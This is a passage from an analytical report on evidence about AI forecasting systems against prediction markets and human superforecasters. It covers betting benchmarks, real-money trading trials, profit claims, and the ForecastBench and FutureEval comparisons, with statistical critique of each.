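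The best live evidence in favour of AI comes from Gu and colleagues, whose work on betting profit includes 94,453 AI forecasts. It builds on Prophet Arena, a benchmark that pairs AI forecasts on real-money markets with the market price at the time. The forecasts came from 18 entries, each a model with a particular prompt, and every entry covered at least 600 resolved events in politics, economics, sport and cryptocurrency. One author works for Kalshi's research arm.

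Five of the 18 entries had positive score gaps with 95% intervals above zero. The table lists them with four others for comparison.

| Entry | Score gap (95% interval) | Best-fitting weight on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) | +0.0076 (0.0014 to 0.0136) | 0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5 | +0.0039 (0.0008 to 0.0073) | 0.87 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (A) | +0.0039 (0.0016 to 0.0063) | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.0033 (0.0003 to 0.0067) | 0.84 |
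| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.0028 (0.0002 to 0.0057) | 0.82 |
| Kimi K3 | −0.0030 (−0.0065 to 0.0004) | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.5 (D) | −0.0065 (−0.0081 to −0.0050) | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.0203 (−0.0258 to −0.0159) | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (A) | −0.0292 (−0.0353 to −0.0233) | −0.06 |

If these gaps use the doubled Brier score from the theoretical part of the work, halving them makes them comparable with the other figures here.

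The last column follows from the profit equation given earlier. Gu and colleagues report the score gap and the divergence from the price, both per dollar staked, and the best-fitting weight on the forecast in an average with the price is

*w* = (score gap + divergence) ÷ (2 × divergence).

For Claude Fable 5, that weight is (12.3 + 16.7) ÷ (2 × 16.7), or 0.87. When its forecasts differed from the price, the probability that best fit the outcomes overall was much closer to its forecast than to the price. The AIA Forecaster's weight in its backtest was 0.33. Both weights are approximate because buying and selling prices differ.

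The models in the main set probably saw market prices before making their forecasts. One of the archived explanations mentions "provided market data", and Gu and colleagues put current market data in the prompt in a later trading trial that used Prophet Arena's template. The results therefore probably show that the best models could improve on a price they were given, but they don't show that those models could have matched it without seeing it.

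If all 18 entries only equalled the market, fewer than one would be expected to have an interval above zero by luck. Five do, which is clearly more, although entries that answer the same questions tend to be lucky together. Based on the published intervals, only Gemini 3.1 Pro (A) would pass a Bonferroni or Benjamini–Hochberg correction for 18 tests, and it would still pass Bonferroni for up to about 40. There may have been more than 18 variants, since the results include GPT-5.5 variants B, C and D but no A, and only variant B of Qwen 3.5+.

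Gu and colleagues compared the models with raw prices, not recalibrated ones. Correcting the usual longshot bias on Kalshi would gain far too little to explain these results, but correcting overconfident prices might gain enough. In the earlier example, that correction gained 0.0045, more than four of the five winning entries did. Several models could have learned the same correction, which would also explain why they succeeded together.

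Prices that contradict each other are another possible source of the gain. Gu and colleagues describe a Kalshi market on whether Dallas would get more than two inches of rain in January 2026. A "yes" contract cost 98 cents with a week to go. Gemini 3 found official records of only 0.48 inches so far. It also found that the market priced exceeding three inches as more likely than exceeding two, which is impossible. It forecast 22%, and the total stayed below two inches. But someone who only compared the prices with each other would also have spotted the mistake. In a test of 1,000 forecasts, one such case adds 0.0009 to the average gap, more than a quarter of GPT-5.6 Sol's lead.

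In thin markets, the price can be unclear. On the day the Atlanta Falcons released the quarterback Kirk Cousins, a contract that paid out if he stayed or retired was on offer at 78 cents. Claude Opus 4.6 read the day's news and put the chance of that at 3%, and Cousins did neither. But a "no" contract cost 83 cents, so nobody was bidding more than 17 cents for "yes". Claude's improvement over the market is 0.61 if the market's forecast is the 78-cent offer, 0.22 if it is the midpoint, and 0.03 if it is the bid. In this case study, Gu and colleagues use the 78-cent offer to measure the disagreement. If the score gaps in the table use the same kind of price, a few nearly empty markets could account for much of the models' lead.

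Gu and colleagues have released the betting data, so others can check these objections. A researcher could estimate a recalibration on the earlier events, apply it to the later ones, and leave out markets with wide spreads or inconsistent prices. If Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 still outperformed the market, the case that they are more accurate would be much stronger.

### Why the results differ

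GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro appear in both the World Cup study by Ding and colleagues and the data from Gu and colleagues, which helps separate the model's effect from the market's. GPT-5.5 scored worse than the price in both. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the worst Brier score of the four agents in the World Cup study but the largest score gap on Kalshi and Polymarket. The most likely reasons are that World Cup odds are harder to improve on than prices in small markets, and that Gemini seldom consulted the odds when it had to look them up. With differences this small, luck may also have contributed.

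The difficulty of ForecastBench is harder to judge. Many of its prices come from small crowds and should be easy to improve on, but its entries had to beat a price ten days newer than the one they saw, whereas the models in Gu and colleagues' data competed with the price at the time. The mix of questions differs too. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that some market questions are about new political situations, while others ask for casualty counts or the price of a commodity on a given date. The second kind requires less judgment, and a simple statistical forecast can do well on it.

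AI's performance relative to the market also depends on how close the market is to certainty. Dominus grouped 423,396 forecasts by price and found that the average entry did best relative to the market when the price was near 50%. Its relative score was 0.035 better there than on near-certain questions, but the difference was only 0.013 for the 90 entries that didn't clearly lose to the market. Lee and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their backtest. A test with many toss-ups will therefore make AI look better than one with many near-certain questions, even if the models and the quality of the prices are the same.

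Seeing the market price explains much of the difference between large losses and near-parity, but a model can't beat the market by copying its price. In an older set of twelve models from the same work by Gu and colleagues, only Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.6 matched or narrowly beat the market, and they also stayed closest to its price. Gemini 3 was within five points of the price on 81% of its forecasts and Claude on 69%, compared with 37% for DeepSeek R1. Newer models in the main set also disagreed with the market less. Divergence from the price per dollar staked fell by three-quarters from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol. That drop would bring a model's losses close to zero, but to beat the market, GPT-5.6 Sol also had to be right more often when it disagreed.

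Evidence about whether newer models add more information is mixed. In the table above, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have weights of about zero and their successors have weights above 0.8, though the successors forecast later and partly different events. On ForecastBench, Vaticinus found that the information models added to the price did not rise between 2024 and May 2026, and that models released in 2026 did slightly worse than those from 2024. But most of the models it measured had no search tools, and its data end too early to show much about GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5. Outside teams' systems with research tools added about 0.004 to the average log score, compared with 0.001 for the plain models, but nearly all of that advantage came from a single round.

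Results against human forecasters suggest that newer models do perform better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the best bots trailed professional forecasters by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by only 0.3 in summer 2026. None of these live tests against prices includes GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4. ForecastBench waits 50 days before it ranks a new model, and a model needs hundreds of resolved questions before a small lead can be distinguished from chance, so live evidence will usually describe models that have already been replaced.

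## AI systems trading with real and simulated money

AI systems that have traded on their own forecasts have mostly lost money. In early 2026, five models lost money on average over a simulated football season, and six others lost real money on Kalshi. One small pilot made a profit, and the founder of an AI company reportedly made a very large one. All these results depend on stake sizes, trading costs and luck as well as the quality of the forecasts.

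### A simulated football season

KellyBench, which Grady and colleagues released in April 2026, has an AI agent bet on the 2023–24 English Premier League season. The agent starts with match results since 1993, player statistics since 2008 and past odds, and writes its own code to predict matches. It can't search the web. On each of 120 matchdays, it sees closing odds and bets on results or on whether a match will have more than 2.5 goals. Five models each bet through the season five times.

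| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Average number of bets | Log loss minus the market's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 115 | +0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 202 | +0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 221 | +0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 360 | +0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 178 | +0.080 |

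With a margin of 5.3% in the odds, random bets lose about 5% of the money staked. The table gives returns relative to the starting bankroll, so the cost of the margin depends on how much an agent bets. An agent that made 115 random bets, each with 1.4% of its starting bankroll, would expect to lose 8%, the same as GPT-5.4 lost. The margin alone would explain Kimi K2.5's loss only if it had staked a quarter of its bankroll on every bet. Some of its stakes were even more reckless. In one run it wrote a correct function for Kelly stakes but never managed to use it, and it accidentally put 98% of its remaining money on Burnley against Luton.

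The rules require a bet on every matchday, but a penny is enough, so this requirement explains almost none of the losses. They came from larger bets that the agents chose to make. Losing all 120 penny bets would cost £1.20, or about 0.5% of the original £220 bankroll. An agent that thought it had no edge could therefore have finished almost level, ahead of every model's average. One run of GPT-5.4 did switch to penny bets after concluding that it couldn't beat the market.

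Log loss is better evidence about the forecasts because it doesn't depend on the size of the bets. All five models gave worse probabilities than the market on the bets they placed. A bettor following Kelly's rule at fair odds, with a log loss 0.016 per bet worse than the market's, would typically lose 84% of their bankroll over 115 bets. GPT-5.4 lost much less than that because it bet cautiously.

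The agents made these forecasts with statistical models they had built, so the results are weaker evidence of how well a language model judges an event from the news. Grady and colleagues told the agents to follow fixed rules and not intuition, because the season was over before the language models' training ended. GPT-5.4 recalled that Manchester City had won 3–0 at Burnley, but still followed its statistical model. Any leakage should have helped the agents, so it doesn't explain their losses. But the closing odds may have reflected team line-ups that the agents hadn't seen, which would have put them at a disadvantage.

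Three of the 25 runs made a profit, each with a different model. When Grady and colleagues resampled the daily returns of Claude Opus 4.6, about a third of the simulated seasons ended in profit. A developer who ran three such seasons and published only the best would have about a 70% chance of reporting a profit.

Grady and colleagues included human entrants to see whether the odds were beatable. One, who had two years' experience of football modelling and a week to prepare, made 5.1% on 39 bets. This does little to settle the question, because by the modeller's own probabilities the same strategy would lose money 38% of the time. Giving Claude Opus 4.6 the checklist that experts had written for grading strategies reduced its average loss over three runs to 0.7%.

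### Real money on Kalshi and Polymarket

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from January 12 to March 9, 2026. From February 9, the models also traded with real money on Polymarket. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model saw current prices and its own positions, and could search the web and trade immediately at the prices on offer. It could put no more than 15% of its account into one market.

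| Model | Kalshi trades | Kalshi return | Polymarket trades | Polymarket return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 361 | −16.0% | 95 | −0.09% |
| Grok 4.20 (test version) | 424 | −20.0% | 18 | −1.85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 452 | −20.5% | 127 | −0.42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 886 | −25.9% | 86 | −2.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 664 | −30.5% | 155 | −1.81% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 129 | −30.8% | 0 | 0.00% |

On Kalshi, the models could choose only from 29 series of markets that the researchers picked. These included share prices, politics and awards, but between 71% and 97% of each model's settled positions were on the weather. The Kalshi losses are therefore weak evidence of how the models would judge an election or a war.

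Trading costs could account for much of the losses. Suppose a model buys a contract at about 50 cents, with a three-cent gap between the buying and selling prices, and sells it before it settles. It loses three cents to the gap and, at Kalshi's standard rate, pays about 1.75 cents in fees each way, for a total of 6.5 cents, or 13% of its stake. The models closed between 51% and 83% of their positions early. GPT-5.2's 452 trades could have been 226 purchases of about $68 each, all sold early. Trading costs would then have been about $2,000, nearly all of what it lost, even if its forecasts were as good as the market prices. Recomputing every trade at the midpoint between the buying and selling prices, without fees, would show how much of the loss came from the forecasts.

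The share of winning positions doesn't show whether an AI's judgment beats the market's, because it ignores the prices the AI paid. A trader who buys at 90 cents has to win nine times in ten to break even, while one who buys at ten cents has to win only once in ten. On Polymarket, Grok 4.20 won 71.4% of its settled positions but lost 1.85% of its money, while GLM-4.7 won only 10.5% and almost broke even.

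The average loss on Polymarket was 1.1%, or 1.4% without Grok 4.1 Fast, which never traded. Zhang and colleagues say they can't tell whether the models chose their markets better there or found more favourable prices. The models also traded less on Polymarket, with 481 trades in four weeks compared with 2,916 in eight weeks on Kalshi, and an account that holds mostly cash can't lose much even if its forecasts are bad.

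The difference between the exchanges is probably smaller than reported. Zhang and colleagues report an average Kalshi loss of 22.6% over the same four weeks. But the six Kalshi accounts together were down 13.8% on February 14 and 24% on March 9, so they lost about 12% between those dates. To reach 22.6%, they would have had to lose another 12% in the five days before February 14.

The result also depended on when the test stopped. Grok 4.20 was up 15.5% after 25 days, following 17 straight days of correct predictions on the weather and financial markets. Five days later it lost 9% in under six hours, when several related positions settled against it at the same time. It finished the test down 20%.

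### A pilot that turned $200 into $360.67

Gu and colleagues ran a shorter test, lasting 26 days in April and May 2026, and got a much better result. Their agent, based on Gemini 3 Pro with web search, traded on Kalshi with $200. Every two hours it reviewed markets due to close in two to 14 days, skipping question types that language models were known to do badly on. It bet more when its forecast was further from the market price, and adjusted its positions as the forecast or price changed.

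The agent filled 236 orders in 129 markets and returned 80%, ending with $360.67 after $26.31 in fees. Gu and colleagues wanted to know whether their betting rule could work with real spreads, fees and unfilled orders. They say they were not trying to establish a reliable trading edge.

Without the three best and three worst trades, the return falls to 24%, so those six trades supplied about $112 of the $161 profit. This adjustment is somewhat unfair to an agent that buys cheap contracts. A 12-cent contract can lose only 12 cents but can gain 88, so dropping equal numbers of extreme wins and losses removes more profit than loss. Still, a few different outcomes could have changed the result greatly.

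A gain of this size proves little, as the wealth bound roughly shows. Even if Kalshi's prices were all correct, a trader could have up to a 55% chance of multiplying the money by 1.8 at some point, depending on how the trader bets.

The pilot's Sharpe ratio, which divides the average return by its variability, allows another estimate. Gu and colleagues report an annualised ratio of 3.35. Over 26 days, that puts the average daily return

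3.35 × √(26/365) = 0.9

standard errors above zero. Luck would do at least as well about one time in five, though a few large wins make this calculation approximate. The published 90% interval for the ratio, 0.90 to 6.12, excludes zero, but it is much narrower than 26 independent daily returns would normally allow.

Individual trades show more about what the model can do. One contract asked whether the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve would hold more than 415 million barrels on April 1. The government had announced a large release of oil, and the agent at first bet on "no". It then worked out that the official count is at 7 a.m. on Fridays and that the first contracts for the oil had been awarded only on the latest Friday, so the count would miss the release. The agent bought 81 "yes" contracts at 12 cents and sold them the next day at 87 cents. Including its earlier bets, it made $45.65 on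 this market.

In another market, the agent noticed that an executive order in the news had been signed the day before the contract's period began, and it made $19.23. Both trades used public information that the price didn't reflect, and neither depended on a general bias. But Gu and colleagues selected these trades, so the examples don't show how often such reasoning succeeds. The oil trade also took place in late March, so the agent had apparently traded before the April–May test, and a fair assessment would need those earlier results too.

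### Reports of much larger profits

In July 2026, Scott Alexander reported two much bigger claims in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The founder of the forecasting company Preseen told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another company, FutureSearch, said it was beating the stock market by 25%.

In *Better Forecasts, Better Decisions*, Agarwal (2026) puts the Kalshi profit at roughly $1.9 million. He led Preseen's first investment round, so he is not an independent source. He says Theo Summer, one of the two founders, made the profit before the company existed, and he doesn't say that an AI chose the trades. Neither he nor Alexander cites an audited account or a list of trades.

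People heard of the account that grew from $35 to $2 million, a factor of about 57,000, because it had made so much money, so luck could explain its gain. If prices were correct, an account named in advance would have at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of ever growing that much, which would make luck a poor explanation.

A gain this large could be luck if it was selected from enough accounts. Gómez-Cram and his co-authors studied 1.72 million accounts on Polymarket, and among that many the bound would allow up to 30 gains of this size by luck. But the total would come near 30 only if everyone gambled wildly, for example by staking everything on sixteen even-money bets in a row. Alexander describes AI systems that bet on hundreds of markets a week. A list of trades would show whether Summer's profit came from thousands of small bets, in which case luck is not a serious explanation, or mostly from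 a few huge ones, in which case it could be.

It would also show whether $35 was the only deposit. If he had added $10,000 along the way, the total gain would be a factor of about 200, which would weaken the bound accordingly.

Even if the whole profit is real and not luck, it could have come from reacting faster than other traders, buying contracts that cost more on another exchange, or earning the spread by posting offers. Alexander gives much of the credit to speed and diligence. The founder told him he couldn't repeat the feat because the easy money on Kalshi is limited and his AI had already taken it. Competitors with similar systems had also arrived. This fits better with an AI that searched thousands of neglected markets for bad prices than with one that could improve on a busy market's price. Finding those prices is useful, but it may involve little forecasting.

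The stock-market claim rests on simulated trading. FutureSearch's *Can AI Forecast Stocks Through Fundamental Analysis?* describes a paper portfolio built on August 5, 2025, from AI forecasts for every company in the S&P 500. It held shares that looked most undervalued and short positions in those that looked most overvalued, with equal exposure to each industry on both sides. FutureSearch reports that by May 2026 the portfolio had an annualised alpha of 21% and a Sharpe ratio of 3.1.

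A ratio of 3.1 over nine months puts the average return about 2.7 standard errors above zero. That is much stronger than the Kalshi pilot's result, and luck would be an unlikely explanation if this was the only portfolio the company tried. But all the positions came from one set of forecasts from one date. If the favoured companies had something in common besides their industries, such as low prices relative to earnings, one market trend could have produced the whole profit. A paper portfolio also doesn't show the cost of borrowing and selling the overvalued shares.

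### Profit without better forecasts

Many human and automated traders on prediction markets make money without being especially good at predicting outcomes. Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* summarises a 2026 study by Joshua Della Vedova, who separated the returns traders made by picking the right side from those due to execution (when and at what price they traded). More accurate traders were not more profitable, because they usually bought after the price had moved. Automated traders behaved more like market makers, who quote prices to others, than like people betting on an outcome.

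*Who Actually Profits from Prediction Markets?*, a blog post by FatherSon, reports that the study covered 222 million trades. According to the post, ordinary traders who picked the winner more than half the time still lost money overall, while automated traders who picked it about half the time made hundreds of millions of dollars in profit.

A trader can usually be right and still lose money, or make money without predicting the event. Someone who buys $1 contracts at 72 cents loses an average of two cents on each if they pay out 70% of the time. A market maker who buys a contract at 48 cents and sells one at 52 makes four cents whatever happens, although he will lose money if he keeps trading with people who know more.

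Della Vedova's finding is weaker evidence that forecasting skill doesn't pay, because anyone can raise their share of winning picks by buying favourites. A fairer measure of skill would compare each trader's implied probability with the price at the time.

Jang, Kim and Zhang (2025), in *The Losing Winner*, found a similar gap with an AI. They trained a small language model to predict whether the Bitcoin market would rise, fall or stay about level the next day. Training made its predictions more accurate but lowered its trading returns. They blame the training objective, which rewarded correct labels without accounting for risk or the size of price moves. For example, a trader who gains 0.5% on each of nine days and loses 6% on the tenth is right 90% of the time but loses money overall.

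This result shows that a developer can improve a forecaster by one measure while making it a worse trader. The model's predictions had improved only relative to its untrained version, so this is not a case of an AI that was more accurate than a market and still lost.

An AI's trading style can also be mistaken for judgment. According to ThinkAdvisor (2026), Claude mostly bet on rising prices in a recent round of Alpha Arena, a trading contest between AI models. Gemini was willing to bet on falling prices, and Qwen took large risks with borrowed money. In a rising market, Claude's preference for betting on rises would earn a profit even if it otherwise chose its trades at random. Qwen's borrowing would enlarge any gain or loss.

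Yupeng Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed this effect from language models' stock trading. They compared each share's returns while a model held it with its returns while the model didn't, adjusting for how much of the time the model was invested. The models' timing was persistently bad. Shuffling the order of the decisions removed most of the timing effect, so it came from when the models bought, not how often. A model with such bad timing could still make a profit in a year when shares did well.

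### When a trading record is evidence of judgment

A profitable record is good evidence of judgment if the account was chosen in advance and its trades, over many unrelated events, still show a profit after allowing for these other sources. Most of the checks need only a log of every order, with the time, the forecast and the prices available at that time.

Suppose an AI buys contracts on Kalshi at 40 cents by posting offers and waiting. The midpoint is 42 cents, Polymarket's price for the same event is 45, and the contracts pay out half the time. The AI makes an average of ten cents per contract before fees.

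| Source of the profit | Cents per contract |
|---|---|
| Buying below the midpoint | 2 |
| Kalshi's price being lower than Polymarket's | 3 |
| Everything else | 5 |

Only the last five cents can be evidence that the AI knew more than the two markets combined, and some of that may still come from speed. If Polymarket's price typically reaches 48 cents within an hour, three of the five cents came from reading the news first. The other two reflect either something that traders hadn't worked out an hour later or a known bias in the prices. Comparing the AI's purchases with randomly chosen contracts at the same price, as described earlier, helps to separate these two explanations.

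An hour is an arbitrary limit, and reading a complicated rule quickly and correctly is also a kind of judgment. In the oil trade, the price moved only when the official figure came out, so the profit didn't come from being a few minutes faster than other traders. An AI that buys seconds after a headline has shown much less judgment.

Gu and colleagues published their agent's trading history, so other researchers could attempt this analysis on the pilot, though 129 markets are too few for a firm answer. Preseen's founder could provide far more evidence by releasing his account statements. If they show thousands of trades, researchers could learn a great deal about where the money came from, even though the account was not chosen in advance.

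## AI systems against panels of the best human forecasters

Most questions that governments and companies ask have no liquid market, so there is no price to beat and no trading record to examine. The strongest human aggregate on such questions is usually a panel of people with good forecasting records. By late 2026 the best AI systems performed so similarly to these panels that published contests could no longer show which was better. This does not show that the two are equally good, and it is poor evidence of how the same systems would do against prices in a liquid market.

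### How a panel's forecasts become one

Organisers usually take the median of the panel's forecasts. Suppose five people give an event chances of 60%, 65%, 70%, 80% and 95%. The median is 70% and the mean is 74%. If the most confident person had said 75% instead, the mean would have fallen to 70% and the median would still have been 70%. Using the median limits how far one wild forecast can move the panel's estimate, but it does the same to a forecast from someone with a good reason to be confident.

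For the mean, there is an exact formula:

members' average squared error = squared error of the mean + variance of the members' forecasts.

In the example, the variance is 0.015, so the mean's Brier score is 0.015 better than the members' average score whether or not the event happens. That is six times the gain from correcting a five-point mispricing. The median has no such formula, but it usually gains a similar amount over many questions.

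An AI that is as accurate as a panel's median forecast is probably more accurate than the typical panelist. A reader of the 2025 ForecastBench post by Bastani and colleagues objected that the post compared a single model's forecast with a crowd's median. This objection applies less to newer systems such as Cassi, which combines the forecasts of several models.

Comparing a team of AIs with a team of people raises a different problem. If each member's error has variance σ² and any two members' errors have a correlation of *r*, the average of *n* members has an error variance of

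σ² × [*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*].

Averaging the forecasts of a ten-member team removes 63% of the error variance if the correlation between members' errors is 0.3, but only 18% if it is 0.8. Bots built on the same language model are likely to make similar mistakes, so a tenth bot may improve a team's average much less than a tenth person would. The result of a contest between teams also depends on how the organisers chose the members and combined their forecasts.

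A plain median isn't the best way to combine a panel's forecasts either. An AI that ties with the median might still lose to the same forecasts combined by a more elaborate algorithm, like the one used in the geopolitical tournament described earlier.

### Equal, indistinguishable or better

A contest produces an average difference in score and an interval around it. If the interval includes zero, the contest has detected no difference. This can happen because the two sides are equally good, or because they answered too few questions.

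To show equivalence, the researcher has to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then show that the confidence interval for the difference (by convention the 90% interval) lies entirely within that margin of zero. Superiority requires an interval entirely on one side of zero. A high p-value establishes neither, and a p-value of 0.9 does not mean there is a 90% chance that the AI and the panel perform equally well.

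### The parity claim of July 2026

At the start of July 2026, Scott Alexander's post on Astral Codex Ten announced in its title that the AI superforecasters had arrived, though its own estimate put parity about six months away. Two weeks later the Forecasting Research Institute answered with results from ForecastBench, under the title *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. It tested each leading system against the assumption that the system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters' median:

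| System | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| Cassi | 0.41 |
| xAI, two entries | 0.16 and 0.15 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.14 |

If Cassi and the panel were equally accurate, Cassi would trail by at least this much 41% of the time. A p-value of 0.14 corresponds to trailing by about 1.1 standard errors. All four results fail to detect a difference. The institute wrote that the results were "more consistent with superforecaster parity than with outperformance", but it published no margin within which it would call the two sides equivalent.

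The scores have stayed close. In October, Harford (2026) reported in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the superforecasters scored 68.9 on the benchmark's overall index and the best AI scored 68.8, a difference of roughly 0.0006 in Brier score. Ordinary people averaged 62.8.

The human data in this comparison are old and limited. According to Dominus, 39 superforecasters made one set of forecasts on July 21, 2024, and by August 2026, 57 of their market questions and 521 of their questions generated from public data had resolved. The overall score weights the two kinds equally, so each market question counts about nine times as much as each data question. A few surprising outcomes among the 57 market questions could change the panel's score by more than the difference between its score and Cassi's.

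No current system answered the same questions as the panel, so ForecastBench must estimate how hard each set of questions was. For data questions, it relies on models that link the sets. If an older model scored 0.03 worse than the superforecasters on the 2024 questions and 0.03 worse than a new system on later ones, the method would rate the new system equal to the superforecasters. But if the older model did worse on the later questions because its knowledge was out of date, the method would overestimate the difficulty of those questions and overrate the new system. To limit this error, ForecastBench excludes models from the estimate once they are more than a year past their training cutoff. The institute still warns that the extrapolation becomes less reliable with time.

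On market questions, where the market price supplies the adjustment, the institute reported that Cassi was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters. An anonymous entry also ranked above them. Dominus's intervals allow a rough test of Cassi's lead. Cassi's score gap over the market was 0.005 larger than the superforecasters', with a standard error of about 0.012. The 95% interval, from −0.020 to +0.029, is wide enough to include a large advantage for either side.

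The institute comes closest to claiming that AI is superior on the data questions, such as whether an inflation rate will rise. On a preliminary leaderboard in July, seventeen entries ranked above the superforecasters on these questions, and the institute concluded that many AI systems "likely outperform" people on them. It gave no p-values for those leads. The conclusion is still plausible, because a program can look up a long data series and calculate how often it has risen, and can do this for hundreds of questions. The institute acknowledges that this gives AI an advantage and regards market questions as the better test of human-like skill.

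### Good Judgment's reply

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts to governments, charities and companies, replied eight days later in *Not So Fast*. It has a commercial reason to dispute that a machine can forecast as well as superforecasters, but most of its objections can be checked.

The main caveat is that the benchmark compares improving AI systems with a human record from July 2024. An old record can still be a fair comparison, but it misleads if the adjustment between question sets is wrong or if people have improved since. They may well have, since top forecasters now use AI to find information.

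Good Judgment also points out that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas its own panels discuss questions and revise their answers. It cites randomised trials in which teams beat individuals. If that advantage carries over, an AI that matched the 2024 median would still be less accurate than the panel forecasts the company sells.

The reply's best-known point is the 0.994 correlation between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the market prices it was shown. But GPT-4.5 is not one of the systems in the July table, and the superforecasters had seen market prices too. Dominus found a price attached to all 90 market questions in the human set, and one superforecaster wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right". Copying market prices alone also would not have been enough to match the panel.

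Good Judgment has a stronger objection, which is that nobody had explored how the top systems use prices. Dominus later began to examine this. Among the top 30 entries, one anonymous system came within half a percentage point of the market price on 67% of its forecasts, and another did so on 58%. We can't tell from the forecasts alone whether these systems copied the price or reached it by their own research.

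A further objection came from superforecasters, in a survey the institute published in February 2026. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes one who expected that, with enough systems tested every two weeks, some system would eventually pass the human mark by chance. This objection applies more to a first-place ranking than to the July claim, which rests on several systems from different developers. Even so, the p-value for whichever system happens to lead overstates the evidence in its favor.

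The institute announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. In mid-October, Harford wrote that more human forecasts were still being gathered. If people and current systems forecast the same questions, there would be no need to extrapolate, but a comparison on another 57 market questions would be about as noisy as before.

### Federal Reserve decisions

The Financial Times compared an AI system's forecasts of US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions with those of the market and the superforecasters. Good Judgment, in an account published in July 2026, describes the test as a backtest starting in November 2024, with controls to keep later knowledge from the model. Good Judgment and Harford both report that the AI was about as accurate as the market.

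The AI's explanations suggest that it scored about the same as the market because it started from market prices and stayed near them. For the April 2026 meeting it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers", and before the September 2025 meeting it named two such sources, including Polymarket. The newspaper concluded that the AI lacked the judgment to see where the market was wrong.

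The superforecasters seem to have done better than the market. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* cites an earlier Financial Times analysis in which they were on average 30% more accurate than futures prices in 2024 and 2025. But the Fed makes only eight scheduled decisions a year, so the AI test could have covered only about 14 decisions and the earlier comparison about 16.

In September 2025 the superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance while the market stood in the low 90s, and the Fed cut. If the true chance was 92%, a forecast of 100% would score better than the market's 92% on 92% of such occasions, but its average Brier score would be worse by 0.0064. Here, as in Karvetski's comparison with Polymarket, a market price pushed away from 50% would be a fairer benchmark. The test detected no difference between the AI and the market. The panel may have been ahead of both, but the test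 covered too few decisions to be sure.

### Ten professionals against ten bots

In FutureEval, a series of contests run by Metaculus, people and bots answer the same questions in the same season, so comparing them requires no adjustment for difficulty. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring round. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus picks for their records on the site, answered 99 scored questions. They had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts and comments, which Metaculus hid from the bots.

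To choose the bot team, Metaculus ranked 173 bots on the other 198 questions in the tournament and took the top ten. This matters, because picking the ten bots that did best on the contest questions themselves would have selected for luck. Each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question was its median. If the event happened, the bot team scored

100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ professionals' probability),

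and if it did not, the same formula applied to the probabilities of "no". Zero means a tie.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6.0 |

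The last interval follows from the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reports for the summer. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals typically gave the actual outcome a probability 22% higher than the bots did, for example 50% when the bots gave 41%. In the summer of 2026, the typical gap was much smaller, for example 50% when the bots gave 49.9%.

Results from three of the first four seasons showed that the professionals were better forecasters than the bots. The bots have since made a real improvement, gaining 18.8 points, or about four standard errors, between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026. Some of that gain may have come from a larger field, since the best ten of 173 bots should be stronger than the best ten of about 100. The further change from spring to summer could easily be due to chance (p = 0.784).

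Neither 2026 season showed a detectable difference. The spring result is better evidence of equivalence than the summer one, despite the larger gap, because it is about 40% less noisy. Its 90% interval runs from about −4.3 to 1.8, so it shows equivalence if five points is an acceptable margin, but that margin is generous. On a yes-or-no question, someone who knows that the chance is 65% scores 4.6 points more on average than someone who says 50%. A five-percentage-point error at even odds, the kind of mispricing that would matter in a market, lowers the average score by only 0.5 points.

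Narrowing the 95% interval to half a point either way would take about 5,100 questions if the noise stayed at the spring's level. Collecting that many would take 17 years at 100 questions a season and three seasons a year.

The individual results favour people more than the team results do. In the summer, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten. This is more impressive because the best of 274 bots should have had more luck than the best of ten people. In spring, nine of the ten professionals had beaten every bot. The bots included Cassi, which soon led the AI systems on ForecastBench, although its developers have kept improving it.

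The teams tied even though the best individuals were human, possibly because the professionals had read each other's comments and shared much of their information. They would then have disagreed less, so taking their median would have added less. The gain from averaging equals the variance of the forecasts. Choosing the bots well was also essential, since a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points in the summer.

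In its July reply, Good Judgment cited Metaculus's statement that Metaculus professionals had led every contest by a large margin. That was true of the seasons reported by mid-2025, but not of the spring and summer seasons, whose results came out in September and December.

### What a place in the Metaculus Cup means

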